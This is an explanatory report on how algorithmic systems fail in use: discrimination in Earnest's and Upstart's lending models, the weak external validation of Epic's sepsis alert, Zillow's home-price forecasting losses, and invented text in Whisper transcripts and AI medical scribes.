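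Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the model themselves, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to its recommendation. They had a five-page list of factors to consider and no instructions for balancing them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. Such a model would reproduce patterns in the underwriters' decisions even after they could no longer make exceptions themselves.

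Earnest could have caught some of this by testing its models for disparate impact, but the attorney general alleged that it never did. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a written certification.

Borrowers could not easily catch it, because their adverse action notices were often wrong or vague, the attorney general alleged. Employees who declined an application picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out college-related factors that the models used, so employees picked some other reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application had been declined, without being able to see how the lending model had produced the decision.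 A borrower who lost points for their college might therefore have received a letter about something else and spent months trying to fix it.

Under the agreement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. It must drop the green card rule and make sure no model replicates it. It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of both, including each model's training data and each rule's thresholds, and have a way to check every reason it gives every applicant in adverse action notices. Testing the rules is sensible because a test limited to risk scores would miss people whom the prescreen had already turned away.

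### Upstart's education data

Upstart, a lending platform that supplies its model to banks and investors, also used information about colleges, but it let outsiders test the model. It launched in 2014 to approve more people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

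Before any testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving institutions", which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one minority-serving college earn $44,000, which is 10% above the average for its group, the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, also 10% above average.

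The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that didn't seem to be the main reason they were useful to the model. However, the monitor tested inputs only one at a time, and a machine learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into something that reveals race. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) acknowledged that the analysis therefore could not rule out proxies.

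The monitor found that the approval impact ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants was below 0.90, its chosen warning level, in early 2021 and again a year later. The published reports don't include the exact ratios. Gaps in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold for concern. The monitor stressed that such gaps are common in credit models and don't by themselves break the law, but under its method the approval gap required a search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that does the same job with a smaller disparity.

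### How the search for an alternative works

The idea comes from disparate impact law, under which a lender cannot justify a model by business need if another model would meet the same need with less harm. Relman Colfax and two technical firms searched for such a model as follows.

1. They measured approval rates by group and went on only if a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90.
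2. They identified the business need, which for Upstart was predicting default and early repayment, since both reduce what a lender earns. They assumed that the current model met it.
3. They built many alternatives, each with a different combination of the existing inputs. They also varied the settings that control how a model learns, and retrained the model each time.
4. They calculated every alternative's prediction error and its impact ratios.
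5. They ruled out alternatives that predicted meaningfully worse, failed ordinary validation checks, or created or worsened a significant disparity for some other protected group.

An alternative can exist because many inputs overlap. If two inputs carry almost the same information about default, dropping the one that correlates more strongly with race reduces the gap with little loss of accuracy.

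The monitor defined "meaningfully worse" using the uncertainty in Upstart's own accuracy figures. Upstart splits its past loans into equal portions, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the one left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every portion, then averages the errors. The error varies between portions, so the average is uncertain. With five portions, the monitor put the standard error at 10 points on Upstart's scale, so it would accept an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points above the current model's.

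Two of the alternatives show what was at stake.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

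Model 2 was within the 10-point limit and was as good as the current model at identifying defaulters. Model 4 removed more of the disparity but was outside the limit and missed more defaulters. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor had evidence that the model overestimated defaults. If it did, some of the extra borrowers would be more profitable than the estimates in the table.

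The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company use the same method on future versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point limit or anything like it. Instead, it tests two models on the same portions of data and looks at the difference between their results on each. The invented figures below show how the two methods can disagree.

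| Portion of past loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 484 | 495 | 505 | 514 | 525 | 504.6 |

The standard error of the current model's average is its standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of portions: 15.8/√5, or about 7. The alternative's average is only 4.6 points higher, so it passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is 4 or 5 points worse on every portion, and the standard error of the average difference is only about 0.2. By Upstart's method, the alternative is therefore clearly less accurate and fails.

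Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, because it tests both on the same borrowers, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor tried to find out by training simplified models on older loans and testing them on loans from early 2019. An alternative that had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. That suggests small differences can disappear in practice. However, the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have affected the result.

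Upstart argued that accuracy matters more to it than to a bank, because it depends on money from lenders and investors who watch its predictions closely. Its practice supports this argument, because it typically updates a model for an improvement of as little as 1 point. A loss of 4.8 points is therefore not obviously trivial to it. The monitor's limit also depends, oddly, on how many portions the tester uses. With 15 portions instead of five, the limit would shrink to about 5 points, although nothing about the business would have changed.

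Still, the search for a less discriminatory model is almost pointless if that model must be just as accurate. Upstart optimises its current model for one measure of error, so a model built to reduce disparities as well will usually do slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, warns that testing under such a standard could become "window-dressing". Some lenders instead decide in advance how much accuracy they will give up, for example 5% on a standard measure, and use the same limit to decide whether an ageing model needs rebuilding. This seems more defensible than either side's position, because a lender that accepts a 5% decline to avoid rebuilding a model has little reason to reject the same decline when it would reduce discrimination.

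Neither courts nor regulators had set a threshold, and the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved. Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 warning level. It had also developed its own search technique, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds back corrections. Upstart planned to use this technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, and the monitor did not check how well it worked.

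### Thin credit files

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" with causes that include credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. There is good evidence that credit scores are less informative for some groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and demographic records and tested how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Since rejected applicants never got the mortgage, the study checked whether they defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan. The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

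A noisy score hurts good borrowers because it gives a lender less reason to treat them differently from the average applicant. If m is the average risk in a group and s is the risk that a person's file suggests, a lender's best prediction in a simple model is

m + r(s − m), where r = V / (V + N).

V is the variance of true risk and N is the variance of the noise in the file. Suppose average risk is 10% in two groups, and an applicant from each has a file that suggests 6%. If N is a quarter of V for the group with better files, r is 0.8 and the prediction is 6.8%, so a lender with a threshold of 8% approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. With that much noise, r is 0.45 and the prediction is 8.2%, so the lender refuses the minority applicant.

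Training a separate model for each group or giving minority borrowers more weight in training barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. This was true of both simple models and machine learning models with hundreds of inputs. About half of the gap was explained by differences in credit files, including the number, duration and types of loans a person had held and whether they had defaulted before. Refusals can perpetuate the problem, because people who can't borrow don't build up the record that would help them borrow later.

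More information about each person could improve credit scores, whereas more billing records would not have fixed the care-management algorithm's bias. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Upstart tried to supply some of the missing information by using education data. But the extra data may itself correlate with race, as the Cohort Default Rate allegedly did at Earnest, so a lender has to measure both how much an input improves predictions for people with little credit history and how it changes approvals in each group.

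### Comparisons with human lenders

Removing algorithms would not remove discrimination, because people deciding case by case also treat groups differently. The best-known comparison, the working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), covers US mortgages. It relies on the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back many of these mortgages, set the price of credit risk themselves. If two borrowers carry the same risk by that pricing but pay different interest rates, the difference can't be compensation for risk.

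The working paper found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, the 7.9-point difference costs about $158 a year. Algorithmic lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders on price and did not discriminate in approving loans.

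The 40% figure calls for caution because the published study reports a weaker result. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found smaller gaps in interest rates at algorithmic lenders than at other lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, those issued from 2009 to 2015 and refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. The gaps were similar for mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies, so algorithmic lenders did not discriminate less on price in much of the mortgage market.

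The working paper suggests that price gaps survive automation because both kinds of lender may charge more where they face little competition, or to borrowers who are unlikely to compare offers. A pricing algorithm that estimated which borrowers shop around could produce a racial gap without using race as an input, even if it predicted default equally well for everyone.

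## Models that do worse in use than in development

Developers usually test a model on past records that they left out of its training data. A good result shows that the model works for similar people, recorded in the same way, at about the same time. Deployers then use it on other people in later years, and it often does worse. The best-documented example is the sepsis alert made by the health-records company Epic. The property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars because of the same problem.

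### Four reasons for the drop

A model may do worse in use because the people it is used on differ from those it was developed on. In a small community hospital, most patients without sepsis have a normal temperature and heart rate, so the patients with sepsis stand out. In a cancer hospital, many patients without sepsis also have fevers and abnormal blood counts, so the same formula will rank patients less well and have a lower AUC.

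Conditions may also change after a model is trained. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. Researchers call both of these problems distribution shift, because the data a model receives no longer follow the pattern of the data it learned from.

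A tester may define the outcome differently from the developer. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. They counted 5,832 cases with the definition most common in research, 3,881 with one for public health surveillance, and 2,366 with one derived from hospital quality reporting. The same model scores had an AUC of 0.89 for the research definition, 0.85 for surveillance and 0.94 for quality reporting.

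Finally, the inputs may already reflect what staff suspect. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. A model that uses antibiotics as an input raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. In a test, this would count as 45 minutes of warning, although the doctor learned nothing from it. This form of label leakage makes a model look more useful in tests than it is, even in the hospital where it was developed.

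### What the Michigan researchers found

Epic developed the first version of its model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model adds up weighted inputs from the health record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported in an information sheet for customers that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

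In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The tool's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12% (Patient Safety Solutions, *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short*, 2021). Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert, was 83%.

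For every 1,000 hospitalisations, those results work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 caught | 159 false alarms | 181 |
| No alert | 44 missed | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 181 patients and caught 22 of the 66 cases, about 10 more than the hospital would have caught by picking 181 patients at random. Clinicians were already treating most of those 22 patients. Only about 5 had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model could have sped up treatment for roughly one in every 38 patients it flagged.

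In the full study, Epic's sepsis model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose treatment was late, a number that press coverage often misread. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), for example, reported that the model identified 7% of the patients whose diagnosis clinicians had missed, but the 183 are 7% of all sepsis cases. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late, or 21% of those who most needed an alert.

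The workload depends on how staff respond to alerts. If they assess a patient only at the first alert, a positive predictive value of 12% means about eight assessments for each case of sepsis. If they reassess the patient every time the score passes 6, to find sepsis that develops within the next four hours, they must do 109 assessments for each case. Anand Habib, a physician who co-wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate, in a podcast interview that MedCity News quoted. The sepsis warning appeared two or three times a day, and Habib thought it distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

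### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic said customers can see the full formula and its inputs.

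The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but the model would also have caught even fewer of the 66 cases. The hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for real alerts, and Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. Tuning could have done little to improve the ranking, since Dutta and colleagues describe the first version as having fixed weights. Epic was right about the 183 patients, but staff would have had to find them among the 6,971 who triggered alerts.

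Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap mainly to the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that "clinicians miss sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Singh thought Epic had used a definition that was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. The gap is therefore partly another case of a model predicting the wrong target. A hospital reading "AUC 0.76 to 0.83" would not have known which definition the figure relied on.

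### Nine hospitals, one model

Researchers from Michigan and two other universities studied the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, although hospitals with many sepsis patients have the most to gain from a good alert. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

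Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. At the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12% of encounters, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. At the two where sepsis was least common, with rates of 4.0% and 4.8%, the AUC was 0.72. The pattern was less consistent at the hospitals in between, where one with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70 and another with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60. With only nine hospitals, the study can't separate the effect of the sepsis rate from the effects of cancer or other illnesses that tend to go with it.

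Patel and colleagues combined these results with two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUC of 0.65, below Epic's entire reported range. The Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so they are not fully independent. The review also shows that a large drop is not inevitable. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, averaged 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own. However, Epic's end-of-life model fell from 0.89 in the company's tests to 0.76 in outside ones.

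### Alerts that came after the doctor's order

The second of those Michigan studies, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested how far the sepsis model relied on clinicians' suspicions. It examined 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and varied only that time.

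| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is useless as a test of early warning because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The second row reflects how researchers usually test such models. Hospitals want to know whether the model can identify sepsis before their staff do. The third row comes closest to testing this, and there the model did no better than chance.

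Leakage explains at most part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is also harder for any model, because the record contains less information. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, the harder task could account for roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15-point fall, and the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians had done may account for the rest. The evaluation method may also lower the AUC, because patients whom nobody suspected of sepsis had their whole stay to reach a high score.

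Still, other evidence also suggests that the alert came too late. In a separate validation on 145,885 encounters, the first version's alerts gave a median warning of zero minutes.

Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients, according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model could help patients even if it adds no information, since an alert might prompt a nurse to give antibiotics that a doctor has ordered but nobody has started. Some sepsis systems have improved care, but a hospital that buys a model to predict sepsis should know if its alerts only remind staff to give care already planned.

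### The revised model

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic released a second version in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. The new version is clearly better, but how much better depends on the test.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on the same 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order, so it relies much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

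False alarms remain common. At the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital can't simply copy another's setting. For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model would catch 25 of 41 sepsis cases and raise 163 false alarms. The old version produced nearly the same number of false alarms there in 2018 and 2019 but caught only a third of the cases, though the comparison is imperfect because the new study defined sepsis differently. The new study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. These were patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, whom the model can't score reliably.

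The new studies can also miss sepsis cases. The consensus definition, as researchers apply it to health records, counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff missed a case and never treated it, researchers would count the patient as not having sepsis and a correct alert as a false alarm.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version without showing clinicians its scores. They repeated the leakage test and found little or no drop in AUC before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. Before the first lactate order, however, the AUC for the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The mix of patients also inflated the overall AUC. About 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, most of whom are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department,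 the AUC was 0.75.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of the model, without local training, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one. The researchers also checked throughout each stay whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse sees. The AUC then fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

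The usual method overstates performance partly because it discards false alarms that patients with sepsis triggered days earlier. Short stays also inflate the results, because half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alarm.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to save nurses time, but this may also silence alerts that matter. If a patient triggers a false alarm at noon and starts to develop sepsis at five, an eight-hour mute hides the warning until eight. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

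Many hospitals haven't switched to the better version. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Why hospitals adopted it untested

By 2021, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the alert, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Michigan was one of them. Singh, who chaired a committee overseeing machine learning there, found that the hospital had a licence for the model but nobody had independently validated it.

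The evidence hospitals had came from the seller, Epic, which kept its performance documents confidential. Outside experts therefore could not check how Epic had defined sepsis or chosen its test patients. A hospital could reasonably assume that the reported AUC of 0.76 or more applied to its own wards.

The software was also easy to turn on. More than half of US hospitals and health systems had Epic's records system, which contained the data the model needed and could show the alert on screens staff already used. A rival product would have needed a new contract and a connection to the records. Hospitals were also under pressure to address sepsis, because federal agencies judge them on it and clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening.

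The news site STAT found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The grant programme still exists, and Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions a $755,000 award to a Louisiana health system. The awards are for using many features, so they don't show that any hospital installed the sepsis model for the money. But because they pay for adoption, a hospital that tests a model and decides against it may earn less.

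Hospitals did not have to check how well the tool worked. Pew noted in 2021 that it had not needed FDA review before use and that no formal system monitored its performance across sites. Local validation takes staff time, since somebody has to extract the scores, decide which patients had sepsis and work out when it began. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends training the new version on at least 35,000 local encounters. A small hospital with 7,000 a year would need five years of records, and its patients or treatments might have changed over that time.

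The easiest useful check is to run the model for a few months without showing staff its alerts, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. The hospital can then count how many cases the model would have caught before staff acted, and how many alerts each ward would have received.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Through Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, Zillow bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow had a strong reason to test these forecasts because it was using them to spend its own money.

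On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In its third-quarter results, it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses for the fourth quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

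US home prices rose unusually fast in the first year of the pandemic, but growth slowed in the summer of 2021. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. A model that expects this to continue forecasts a price of about $437,000 in six months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $412,000. Because a mistake about the market affects every home the company owns, it doesn't average out over many purchases the way mistakes about individual kitchens do.

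Sellers can add to a company's losses even when its model is right on average, because they know things about their homes that the model misses. Suppose the model values ten similar-looking homes at $300,000 each, but five are worth $320,000 and five are worth $280,000 because of damp or noisy neighbours. If the company offers $300,000 for each, the owners of the better homes refuse and the others accept, so it loses $20,000 on every purchase. Economists call this adverse selection. It also changes the population, so a test on all ten homes is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on the five that the company buys. Zillow blamed its losses on forecasting and did not say how much adverse selection had contributed.

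Zillow lost money on individual homes because its forecasts were wrong, but its total loss also depended on how many homes its managers chose to buy. It bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. If the model led Zillow to overpay by $20,000 on each home, the same error would cost about $76 million on the second quarter's purchases and $194 million on the third's.

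Growing that fast also made the error harder to notice. A company learns whether a forecast was right only when it sells the home, and Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. It could have limited its purchases until the previous batch had sold at the predicted prices, or made lower offers to allow for error, though it would then have lost sellers to competitors. Barton acknowledged that the forecasts had missed in both directions. Earlier in 2021, Zillow had sold homes for more than it expected, and those forecasting errors were also a reason to slow down, even though they were profitable.

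## Invented text and skewed judgments from language models

Unlike the sepsis alert and Zillow's forecasts, which gave users numbers, a language model produces text, such as a draft of a patient's note, a verdict on a résumé, or a loan decision with reasons. That text may include invented details. The model's judgments may also change with the wording, order or format of the input, even when the facts stay the same.

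### How a language model produces an answer

A typical scoring model calculates one number from a fixed list of inputs, so the same blood pressure and lab results produce the same score. A language model writes its answer one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is based on the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of existing text, so it learns what usually comes next.

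Language models write what is likely to come next in a text, which is often true but not always. Suppose a tool is writing up a doctor's phone call about a rash and reaches the heading "Examination". In most of the notes it learned from, a description of the skin follows that heading, so the tool is likely to write one even though the doctor never saw the skin. Nothing in the basic process checks each sentence against the recording, and the invented sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones.

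Speech recognition models such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, choose words in a similar way but also use the audio. The next word is much less certain during silence or background noise than during clear speech, so the model may output a sentence that was common in its training data.

The instructions are part of the text too, so changing them changes the probabilities. The order of the information can also matter. Suppose a model compares two equally good résumés and picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically would give Adams a 60% chance against Young. Shuffling the list would remove Adams's advantage, but the result would still depend partly on who happened to come first.

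### Invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. They used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Because Whisper tends to invent something different each time, they looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and ran longer than the speech. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a mixing bowl and softened butter in April, and an egg wash in May.

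A manual check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, because they contained violence, false names or health conditions, or phrases that sounded as if they came from an online video. In one, Whisper added that a boy who was about to take an umbrella killed "a number of people". In another, it ended the story of Cinderella with "Thank you for watching!"

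Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in segments with longer pauses. Koenecke and colleagues point out that these errors could also matter in hiring, since some employers transcribe video interviews and use software to score the text.

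By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based transcription tool from the company Nabla, according to *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla had trained its version further on medical language and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. The company estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool also erased the recordings, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said.

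The article doesn't identify any patient harmed by an invented passage, and medical confidentiality makes such cases hard to find. The 1.4% figure can't show whether patients were harmed, because it describes the general version of Whisper on short interview clips, and Nabla's product was different.

Buyers may not see the problem in a vendor's accuracy figures. The usual measure is the word error rate,

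(S + I + D) / N,

where S, I and D are the numbers of words that the software substituted, inserted and deleted, and N is the number of words the person spoke. In a 1,000-word consultation, 60 small slips give a rate of 6%. So do 48 small slips and one invented 12-word sentence about a drug. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, recommend reporting invented text separately for this reason. They also tested six commercial services on recordings transcribed in October 2023. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia.

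Whisper has improved since the first study. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. Some of that drop may be luck, since they had chosen those segments because Whisper had invented text in them before. But in a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, they found only one new case of invented text.

Whisper still invents text for many recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, large-v3, did so for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87% for the same version on a different set of sounds, and cut it to 27% by adjusting the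 model's internal calculations. These rates don't describe ordinary consultations, which are mostly speech, but a consultation may include silence while a doctor examines a patient.

Models from other developers can also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer ones on recordings of noise and found that they wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. A model trained to recognise when it was uncertain wrote text for only 4.5%. Koenecke and colleagues had thought the problem was specific to OpenAI, because five other companies' services invented nothing on the same 187 segments. That was weak evidence, as they had chosen segments where Whisper had failed. Whisper's errors can also spread, because some developers train their own models on its transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

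### What AI scribes leave out and make up

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It can omit something important, invent something that nobody said, or get a real detail wrong, such as the dose of a drug.

Before Ontario's government approved AI scribes, its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved vendors made errors in these tests. Seventeen left out key details of the patients' mental health problems in at least one test, and six did so in both. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".

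These are counts of vendors that made a given error at least once, so they don't show how often each product fails. The test may also have made the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times.

The vendors won approval anyway because accuracy counted for 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. According to CP24 (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had come up during testing and that doctors make the final decisions. The tests involved no patients, but finding errors in a test protects patients only if the buyer acts on them.

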